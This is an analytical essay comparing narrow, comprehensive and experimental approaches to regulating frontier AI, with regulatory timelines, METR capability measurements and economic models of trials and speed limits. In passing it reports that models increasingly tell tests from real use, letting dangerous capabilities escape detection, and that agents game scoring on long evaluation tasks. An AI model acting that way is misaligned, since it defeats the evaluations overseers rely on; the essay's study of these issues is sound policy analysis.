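# Can incremental, experimental rulemaking keep pace with frontier AI?

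## Narrow rules, comprehensive laws and how regulators learn

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence have two basic approaches to choose from. The first is incremental rulemaking, a series of narrow rules that each address one application or risk. A government might regulate recommendation algorithms first and synthetic video a year later. China is the usual example. The second is a comprehensive law that covers most uses of AI and sets common categories, duties and powers, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Under either approach, frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are hard to regulate because companies keep replacing them and officials often learn how a model affects people only after a great many people have started using it.

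A third term, experimental rulemaking, means making rules as provisional trials, with a planned way to observe the results and revise. It is easily confused with incremental rulemaking because governments that write narrow rules also tend to rewrite them, but a rule's scope is a separate choice from how firmly a government commits to it. A legislature can permanently ban a single use of AI and assign nobody to check the effects. A government can also reopen a very broad law almost at once, without having learned anything from it. In autumn 2025, the European Commission announced that it intended to revise the AI Act, which had not yet come into full force. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser report that commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the move.

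Gubler (2014), in *Experimental Rules*, defines an experimental rule strictly. It must expire automatically, and regulators must design it to generate data that they then use to choose a long-run policy. A tax break that lapses after two years because the money ran out is temporary but not experimental, since nobody designed it to produce data. Philipsen, Stamhuis and de Jong (2021), in *Legal enclaves as a test environment for innovative products*, make the same point about temporary legislation in general, and they distinguish two things a government might test. Sometimes it exempts a firm from existing law so that the firm can try a product in real conditions while officials watch for side effects. This is much like a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which firms test products under agreed conditions. Britain's financial regulator launched the first sandbox in 2016. At other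 times the government tests the rule itself, often by applying it to part of a sector and keeping the rest as a control group. A policy pilot, which tries a policy in selected places before a decision on national adoption, is a test of this second kind. Officials may learn very little from watching a product in a sandbox about whether a proposed rule would work.

Politicians may also have cynical reasons for calling a policy an experiment. The Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* argues that they use the label when opponents would block a permanent programme, and that the people who benefit then defend the programme and keep calling it experimental because the label protects it. An expiry date is therefore weak evidence that anybody is running a trial. Better evidence would be an advance statement of which results would lead the government to drop the rule.

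### Acting before the effects are clear

The case for provisional rules starts from what Collingridge (1980) called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, a government could still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its effects to choose a direction. By the time the effects are plain, firms and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Chesterman (2023) applies this dilemma to AI and concludes that the underlying question about any emerging technology is when, rather than whether, to regulate it.

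*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed, but those who act early may entrench interventions that do not work. The second worry adds to Collingridge's version because rules, like technologies, become harder to change with time, once companies have organised themselves around complying with them.

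In practice the dilemma bites less than its bluntest statement would suggest. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, looked back over some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and asked, for each kind of risk, how much regulators knew and how much they could control. They did well when the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, since a novel engine still emits known pollutants. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation. Nobody could calculate the risks of those systems precisely, but a limited number of competent organisations ran them, almost everyone agreed on strict control, and engineers could add redundant layers of safety. Strong control made up for weak knowledge. (Parson concedes that a few decades without catastrophe may be too short a record to prove much about rare disasters.)

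Parson lists artificial intelligence as a hard case, alongside nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Each is a loose bundle of techniques that the public treats as one thing because they share a name. A regulator who draws a boundary around such a bundle will probably catch harmless activities and miss dangerous ones, and small technical changes can move a developer across the boundary, as happened with clumsy bans on cloning and stem-cell research. Frontier AI is arguably an easier case than AI in general. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so these companies are a little like the operators of nuclear plants. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download, the better comparison is with another of Parson's examples, the gene-editing kits that hobbyists could buy for about $200.

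Parson concludes that if governments must impose controls before they understand a risk, they need to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect those controls later, and they should hand more of the decisions to technically competent bodies. He admits that this moves power from elected legislators to experts. Collingridge had reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. He gave up on better forecasting and recommended decisions that people can reverse and correct.

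The Collingridge dilemma would exist even if parliaments could legislate overnight. The pacing problem, the subject of Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's (2011) book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, is about speed. Technology is accelerating, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower over recent decades. One of the book's examples comes from American air pollution law. Congress tied a set of clean-air requirements to the ozone standard of the day and made no allowance for a change in that standard, even though the same statute ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Enforcing the old requirements unaltered after an update would have been absurd.

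Marchant and colleagues list remedies for the pacing problem that include sunset clauses, compulsory periodic reviews, single-issue statutes, and broad principles in place of detailed prescriptions. Some suit a sequence of narrow rules and some suit a comprehensive law. The pacing problem is a reason to revise rules faster, but it doesn't by itself determine how broad they should be.

*The science of "muddling" through* (Lindblom, 1959) makes an older argument for moving in small steps. Lindblom imagined an administrator responsible for controlling inflation. In principle, this person could rank every relevant social value, list every possible policy (including the abolition of markets) and compute the best one. A more realistic administrator would try to keep prices level, consider one or two other goals and ignore the rest. Lindblom thought that no one knew enough about society to avoid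 repeated errors, but that an administrator who moved in small steps could often correct them fairly quickly. Earlier steps show what similar steps are likely to do, and each new step tests the forecast behind the last one. No step depends on a prediction beyond anyone's knowledge.

Over half a century, scholars have been sympathetic to this argument but also critical of it. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that muddling through has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, though its separate rules of thumb are thriving in many fields. Pal (2011), in *Assessing incrementalism*, notes that theories of path dependency, on which early choices constrain later ones, have challenged the assumption that policymakers can reverse incremental changes. Frontier AI raises doubts about another assumption, that past steps are a guide to "similar" steps. It isn't obvious that a regulator can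 learn much from a rule for chatbots about how to regulate software agents that act on their own.

### Vertical and horizontal regulation

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023) give the most direct comparison of the two approaches for AI in *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*. They call a regime "vertical" if it has different regulations for different applications or types of AI, and "horizontal" if one comprehensive regulation covers the many effects AI can have. In the terms used above, vertical regulation is incremental and horizontal is comprehensive. When they wrote in February 2023, China had issued its first two algorithm regulations and the AI Act was still a draft.

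A vertical regulator can address an existing harm without making the rule fit every other use of AI. China required providers of recommendation algorithms to avoid overworking delivery drivers, and required providers of synthetic media to get consent before altering a person's face or voice. Neither duty would make sense for the other technology. Legislators can also see which tools worked and use them in the next rule, or eventually in a broader law. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, cite speed as another advantage, since Chinese ministries can issue or amend an administrative regulation much faster than the national legislature can pass a statute.

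For this to work, agencies have to coordinate. Otherwise each new department will invent its own tools from scratch, and the result will be a patchwork of rules that are expensive to follow and make little sense as a whole. Agencies also need money and technical staff, without which, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan warn, companies will outmatch them.

A horizontal law gives companies a fixed set of regulatory tools to plan around. It lets a government concentrate scarce staff on problems that recur across applications, such as transparency and robustness, and it leaves fewer gaps where an overworked sectoral regulator has not addressed AI. But the legislature must be able to amend the law, because a static one is unlikely to remain effective as the technology changes quickly. A law this general must also leave the detail to others. The AI Act leaves much of it to technical standards, which turn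 general legal duties into testable requirements. Industry has historically driven the bodies that write such standards, and if they write weak ones, the law will be weak even if its text is strict.

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan conclude that neither horizontal nor vertical regulation can stand alone. No single law can set meaningful requirements for every application of AI, so a horizontal regime needs standards bodies, courts or sectoral regulators to work out the specifics for each area. Unconnected vertical rules create a mess for both regulators and companies, so a vertical regime needs some shared tools. China's best example is its algorithm registry, which one regulation created and the next reused. Developers use it to give regulators information about their algorithms, including the sources of their training data.

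This commentary covers two young regimes, one of them not yet law when it was written, and is stronger on design than on results. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan thought that European regulators could fit new applications into the Act's existing risk categories. But general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks, fitted those categories badly, and legislators had to add a separate set of obligations for them before the Act passed, as Zou and Zhang recount. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan also point out a complication in the comparison. Narrow rules should go out of date quickly, but some of China's are so vague that officials can demand almost any change they like from a company. Some of the flexibility that observers credit to the vertical approach may therefore come from official discretion, and a country whose courts limit that discretion couldn't copy it.

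Five public bodies come up repeatedly in this field. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, has led the drafting of its national AI rules. TC260, the cybersecurity committee of China's standards administration, writes the technical standards that companies and officials use to apply those rules. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models and works with developers on voluntary standards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests advanced models and studies their risks. CAISI and the British institute do not write binding rules, so a government can have people who understand frontier models but nobody with both that knowledge and the power to act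 on it.

### The learning cycle and two measures of success

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the choice between regulating badly now and regulating too late, because it assumes that a government gets only one chance to regulate. They want regulators to keep learning throughout the life of a regulation. A regime can fail at any of five steps in this process: noticing a risk, writing a rule, observing what happens, revising the rule, and keeping the knowledge for next time.

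Regulators can find it hard to notice the risks that matter. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that in the early days of steam trains, authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above twenty miles an hour and neglected exploding pressure vessels. AI regulators have the further difficulty that models can react to being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape detection before release.

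*Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017), a recommendation to federal agencies from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), usefully distinguishes between information about a problem and information about how well different solutions work. Agencies need both. A registry of algorithms helps with the first but provides little evidence of whether a rule reduced any harm. To find that out, officials need to compare places, firms or periods with different rules. If a uniform national rule starts everywhere on the same day, they can only compare conditions before and after it, and in AI a great deal else changes in that time.

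Revision tends to stall for political reasons. Agreement on a rule is hard to reach, and institutions prefer stability, so rules persist even when the evidence no longer supports them. The last step, sharing lessons between departments, gets the least attention. If only the department that wrote a rule learns from it, the next department to write one starts from nothing.

Two measures show how well a regime gets round this cycle. The first is regulator expertise, meaning whether officials can test a model, judge a company's safety claims and predict what a rule will do. It has no agreed scale, and the number of technical staff is only a rough proxy. The second is response time, the time from a risk becoming visible to an enforceable duty that addresses it. If researchers demonstrate a dangerous capability in March and a binding duty applies from the following January, the response time is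 ten months, even if the government announced or adopted the rule earlier. The date of legal effect can also mislead, because a general duty may apply before anyone has written the standard an inspector needs to check compliance.

A regulator can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A ministry that bans a product within a week responds quickly but may learn nothing about the product. A careful three-year trial could teach officials a lot, but leave the risk uncontrolled in the meantime or end after people have stopped using the model. Legislators can sometimes act before a risk appears by writing a capability trigger, a duty that applies once a model reaches a stated ability or size. The response time falls to zero if the trigger tracks the right thing, but otherwise somebody has to notice the mistake, and the regulator is back at the first step.

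## How long rules take and how fast AI advances

A government's response to a new risk has four stages: noticing, drafting, commencement and first enforcement. Noticing ends when officials decide to act. Drafting lasts from that decision until the text is final, including any consultation and votes. Commencement is the wait between the final text and the day its duties apply, which gives firms time to prepare. First enforcement is when an authority first uses the rule against a company. Drafting and commencement are the easiest stages to compare because they produce dated official documents.

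The Chinese dates below are for the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in 2023. The European dates are for the AI Act, including the later amendment that postponed some duties. The United States has no federal rule covering AI as a whole, so the last column gives general legal minimums and an average. The average comes from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which studied 16 federal rules in 2009. It found that agencies took about four years on average to complete a rule, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen.

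| Stage | China's generative AI measures | EU AI Act | Typical US federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft or proposal | 11 April 2023 | 21 April 2021 | Public comment usually lasts 30 to 60 days |
| Final text published | 13 July 2023 | 12 July 2024 | About 4 years after work begins |
| Commencement | 15 August 2023 | Entry into force 1 August 2024; general-purpose model duties 2 August 2025 | At least 30 days after publication, or 60 for a major rule |
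| Enforcement powers | 15 August 2023 | 2 August 2026 for general-purpose models | Usually from the rule's compliance date |
| Postponed duties | None | High-risk systems: from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (stand-alone uses) and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (AI inside regulated products) | Varies |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a convenient starting date for measuring how quickly rules on generative AI followed. China's measures took effect about eight and a half months later. The CAC published a draft roughly halfway through that period, and firms had only a month between the final text and the date it took effect. The authorities first visibly used the rule at the end of August 2023, when they cleared several chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, for general release.

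The European Union's duties for general-purpose models applied about 32 months after ChatGPT's release, but the Commission could not fine a model provider until month 44. Response time is measured to an enforceable duty, so 44 months is arguably the right figure. Drafting took less than half of that time, since the Act entered into force in month 20 and legislators chose to phase it in over the other 24 months. A comprehensive law doesn't have to take effect that slowly. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 were given until August 2027 to comply. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because the technical standards were late, and those duties will first apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

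If an American agency had started work on a rule the day ChatGPT was released and kept to the average pace, it would have published the final rule at the end of November 2026. That average comes from only sixteen rules, and agencies can sometimes issue a rule without taking public comment first. The Commerce Department did so in January 2025 for export controls on advanced chips and model weights. Four months later, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the controls.

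### How METR measures progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the best-known measure of the speed of AI progress, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is measured. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

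METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *p* is the probability that the model succeeds and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. The horizon therefore measures difficulty and has nothing to do with how long an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

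In March 2025 the leading models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By October 2026, METR's fit for the period after 2023 gave a shorter doubling time of about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. On 20 November METR published a larger update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update found some capabilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

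Some weaknesses in the measure affect the horizons more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect how often they double. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to more capable people, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that might change the trend.

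A bigger problem is that the measurements become unreliable at long horizons. In August 2025, the month the EU's model duties began, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, three months before the Commission could enforce those duties, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Long tasks also give agents more opportunity to game the scoring. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks of more than eight hours.

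METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. METR has found that agents do considerably worse when people judge their work as a whole. The November update tested this by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. That would mean 129 days is too short a doubling time for ordinary research work, though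 four months of data from one company can't settle the matter.

### Is progress speeding up?

A fixed doubling time already implies very fast growth. If AI systems help build their successors, the doubling time could shrink, and governments that planned around the old one would fall behind.

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave METR access to internal benchmark scores, computing and staffing data, and about fifteen employees over eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The underlying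 measurement is an index of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

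There are good reasons for caution. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can check only the weaker evidence for them.

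Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. It found that AI was automating some components of research while people remained involved. This is consistent with the short task horizon that Naam found in Google's internal data, since people have to stay involved if AI can reliably complete only short pieces of the work.

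Both assessments could be right, since they describe different companies. METR's lower figure for all developers would also make sense if one laboratory has accelerated and others have not, or not yet. The evidence for acceleration is fairly strong at Anthropic but much weaker for the industry as a whole. A regulator could reasonably plan around a doubling time of about four months and check whether its plans would still work if the doubling time were two months.

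Regulators may also notice an acceleration late. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that, judging only by released models, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed. The acceleration became clear once METR included Anthropic's internal models. Companies themselves may be slow to recognize the signs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

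### Counting doublings

A simple calculation puts the two timetables together. If *T* is the response time and *d* is the doubling time, then the number of doublings that take place during the response is

N = T / d

If *d* is four months, China's 8.5 months equal about two doublings, the EU's 32 months equal eight, and its 44 months equal eleven. The table shows the same calculation with METR's doubling time of 129 days, for which each period is counted in exact days, and with the older seven-month trend. The American row counts from the day ChatGPT was released, as if an agency had begun work then.

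| Response, counted from 30 November 2022 | d = 7 months | d = 4 months | d = 129 days (range for 104 to 158 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures take effect | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.5) |
| EU model duties apply | 4.6 | 8.0 | 7.6 (6.2 to 9.4) |
| EU enforcement powers begin | 6.3 | 11.0 | 10.4 (8.5 to 12.9) |
| Average US rule reaches a final text | 6.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 (9.2 to 14.0) |

Two doublings multiply the time horizon by four, and 10.4 multiply it by about 1,350. If the pace of time horizons were to double as well, every entry in the last column would double, and even a Chinese-style rule would take four doublings to arrive. But METR measured the acceleration on a different index, so it may not apply to time horizons. METR's 129-day doubling time describes progress after 2023, and China had finished its measures by August of that year, so the seven-month column may well be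 more accurate for China.

The choice of *d* doesn't affect how the jurisdictions compare. China's duties arrived almost four times as fast as Europe's, whether the doubling time is two months or two years. The value of *d* helps show how different the technology might be by the time a rule arrives, though *N* is only a crude guide to that.

Risk does not rise in step with the length of the tasks AI can complete. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the difficulty of a task for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Since equal multiples of task length don't represent equal gains in ability, they are unlikely to represent equal increases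 in danger. A chatbot can encourage a vulnerable teenager to self-harm even if it can't complete a programming task that takes a person eight hours. Other risks may hardly change for several doublings and then rise sharply when a model can complete the last step of an attack.

*N* also depends on the starting date chosen. The Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released, so the Act was not originally a response to chatbots. Someone who thought the risks of language models were visible in 2020 would add more than two years to every response time in the table. A rule also does not automatically go out of date with each doubling. For example, a duty to label synthetic video makes as much sense for a model with a ten-hour horizon as for one with a ten-minute horizon.

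### Applying an existing power

The calculation's most serious omission is regulators' existing powers. It treats every response as a new rule, but a regulator that already has a suitable power can skip the drafting and commencement stages. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked the service there. The order came after about one doubling, before China had published a draft.

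The Commission proposed the privacy law in January 2012, and it applied from May 2018, more than six years later. It was therefore already in place when ChatGPT appeared. A broad law can take years to produce and still allow a regulator to act on a new product within months. China had a similar advantage on a smaller scale, because its rules on synthetic media, which took effect in January 2023, already covered software that generates text or answers questions.

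Regulators can use an existing power only against the risks it covers. The Italian authority objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI reopened the service at the end of April with more privacy information and an age check. If the concern had been that ChatGPT could help people write malicious software, the same authority would have had very little power to act.

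Governments can also stretch an old power to cover a new risk, though the resulting rules are less durable. In October 2023 President Biden used the 1950 Defense Production Act to order companies training very large models to report on their safety tests. The requirement applied from late January 2024, 14 months after ChatGPT's release and much sooner than an average federal rule would have. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

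When a risk falls outside existing powers, the advantage moves to whoever can write new ones quickly. Suppose that any regulator needs 4 months to apply a power it already has, as in Italy. Suppose too that a new narrow rule takes 8.5 months, as in China, and a change to a comprehensive law takes 39 months, the time from the AI Act's proposal to its entry into force. If a regime's existing powers cover a share *s* of new risks, its average response time in months is

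4s + w(1 − s)

where *w* is the time it needs to write a new rule. A narrow regime that covers one new risk in five would average 7.6 months. To match that, the comprehensive regime would have to cover about 90% of new risks. The shares are invented, and 39 months is too pessimistic for an amendment that legislators treat as urgent or that the Commission can make alone. Still, the example shows how much a comprehensive law depends on its drafters' foresight. The average also conceals the worst case, which is that the remaining tenth of risks would go without a rule for more than three years, or about nine doublings.

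Acceleration inside a laboratory may be one of those risks. The AI Act's duties apply to models placed on the market. Its recitals exclude a model that a company develops and uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether an unreleased model that helps design its successor fits that description. METR was able to examine such models only because Anthropic agreed to give it access.

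## When it pays to experiment before regulating fully

Responding slowly may give officials time to learn, a benefit that a count of doublings leaves out. Economists distinguish learning by doing from learning by waiting. The first means using a new technology more and seeing what happens, and the second means holding its use steady while researchers run tests and slow effects appear. Schools will mostly find out how chatbots affect homework by letting pupils use them, whereas a laboratory can test an unreleased model to see whether it gives useful advice on making a pathogen.

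Learning by doing exposes people to something that may turn out to be dangerous, perhaps after they can no longer give it up, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits. Neither is worthwhile unless the new information could change a decision, so a regulator who would approve a product whatever the trial showed has no reason to hold one. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a company considering an AI system. The company can deploy it, wait for a better one, or pay for a limited pilot, and the pilot has value only if it changes what the company can do when it decides later.

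### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Most economic models of technology regulation include only one kind of learning, but *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines two. In its model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. In each period, a firm chooses the technology's level, which can represent how far the firm has developed it or how widely the firm has deployed it. The firm can raise the level but never lower it. A higher level brings society larger gains if the technology is beneficial and larger losses if it is harmful.

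The firm's interests also differ from the public's. It may bear only part of the harm or collect an outsized share of the gains, so on the same evidence it wants to go at least as far as the regulator does. Both learn as the level rises and as time passes. The firm knows everything the regulator knows and possibly more, but the regulator doesn't know how much more. The regulator can tax or subsidise any path the firm takes, or ban it with an infinite tax.

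An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the level in each period. Below the cap the firm pays nothing and does as it likes, and it may not go above the cap. The regulator decides how far to raise the cap as evidence comes in. To set it, the regulator works out how far it would take the technology if it were in charge of development and had only its own information. In symbols, it chooses the levels ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … that maximise

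E[ Σ βᵗ⁻¹ V(μₜ, ℓₜ) ]

where V is society's expected payoff in a period, μₜ is the probability at that point that the technology is beneficial, and β is a discount factor below one. These levels become the caps.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy, the speed limit, gives the best worst-case guarantee. A policy's guarantee is how well society does on average when the firm's private knowledge and motives are the worst possible for society under that policy. No policy can guarantee more than the regulator's own plan would achieve, because the firm might know nothing extra, and then the regulator could do no better than choose the path itself. The speed limit also never does worse than that plan. A firm may stop below the cap, but since it is more eager than the regulator, it does so only after learning something that would have made a regulator with the same information hold back too.

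A tax on each step forward lacks this protection. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) presents an earlier model of a technology whose harm would come as a rare disaster. Each step without a disaster makes the firm just confident enough to take the next one, although a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. The resulting losses can be arbitrarily large, and only a hard cap prevents them.

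The speed limit also has a political advantage. Among policies with the best guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through, so it doesn't depend on officials keeping a promise they regret.

The policy guarantees only that society will do as well, on average, as if the regulator had run the technology on its own information. This guarantee is weak if the regulator is badly informed, so expertise matters more to the policy than its simple form suggests. The model also doesn't specify when to start. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them had taught people a great deal. They leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

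### Why gradual adoption can be optimal

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will cause a disaster, which arrives at rate λ. When the disaster arrives, a sector that has switched is unable to switch back with probability η. Damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

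Society learns by waiting. As long as no disaster happens, the probability that one is coming falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output it would gain today exceeds μ × λ × η × the loss from being stuck with that technology after a disaster. This threshold falls as μ falls, so the least dangerous sectors should switch first and the others follow. Adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up.

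In the numerical example, the probability of a disaster, μ, starts at 20%. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors could not switch back, and damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

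A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a short delay sacrifices little relative to very large future gains. The result reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's output. The 40- and 60-year figures are not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the parameters are.

Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order if the most harmful uses are profitable. A single tax on all sectors can slow adoption but not change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "sandbox", which they define more broadly than the supervised programmes usually given that name. Low-damage sectors can adopt freely, while high-damage sectors have to wait until a set date. They see a similar idea in the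 high-risk categories of the EU's AI Act, and they recommend updating such policies as society learns more.

Their argument depends heavily on the assumption that society learns about harms over time even if nobody uses the technology. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the alternative, learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm rises with the number of users. If society can reverse adoption, learning by doing is a reason to adopt faster, because problems surface sooner. If it cannot, the best rate depends on prior beliefs. Someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm should slow down a little, in case the evidence turns out badly. A pessimist who would otherwise not use the technology at all may have reason to experiment on a small scale to learn about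 the harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a technology yields benefits of 10 a year at full scale but has a 5% chance of being dangerous, in which case full use causes a one-time loss of 1,000. A government with a two-year horizon can allow full use, ban the technology, or hold a one-year trial at a tenth of the scale and then allow full use if the technology proves safe. Assume for now that the trial always reveals any danger and that the government can then stop.

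| Choice | Harm proportional to use | Any use triggers the whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full use for two years | 20 − 50 = −30 | 20 − 50 = −30 |
| Trial, then full use if safe | 1 − 5 + 9.5 = 5.5 | 1 − 50 + 9.5 = −39.5 |
| No use | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, 1 is the benefit during the trial year. If harm is proportional to use, a dangerous technology causes 100 in harm during the trial, which averages to 5 given the 5% chance of danger. The 9.5 is a full year's benefit multiplied by the 95% chance of getting it. The trial is the best choice in the first column and the worst in the second, where it carries the entire risk and gives up most of the first year's benefit.

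The trial also loses its advantage if the danger is very unlikely or very likely. With proportional harm and a probability of danger *p*, the trial is worth 11 − 110*p* and full use is worth 20 − 1,000*p*. Immediate full use is better if *p* is below about 1%, and no use is better if *p* is above 10%.

### Three conditions for a useful trial

The trial was the better option because harm grew with exposure, appeared during the trial, and stopped when the government told the firm to stop. Each of these conditions may not hold for AI.

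**Harm grows with exposure.** This assumption is reasonable for fraud, bad medical advice or emotional dependence on a chatbot, where a tenth of the users probably means about a tenth of the victims. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) builds it into a model in which the best policy is to try a risky system on a limited group and then either release or withdraw it. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example of such a trial. If a system can help someone make a biological weapon, however, one user may be enough to cause a disaster. Choosing users carefully then reduces the risk much more than having fewer of them.

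Limiting deployment also does nothing about dangers that arise before it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) separates the danger of using a model of a given ability, which accumulates each month, from the danger of training a more capable one. A small trial reduces only the danger from use. A pause in development removes the danger from training, but the danger from use continues because existing models remain in use.

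Some harm grows faster than exposure. Automated propaganda, for example, might do little harm until most of the public is reading it. If harm rose with the square of use, a trial at a tenth of the scale would cause only a hundredth of the damage, and the worked example would give 1 − 0.5 + 9.5 = 10. But harm this small is also easy to miss during a trial.

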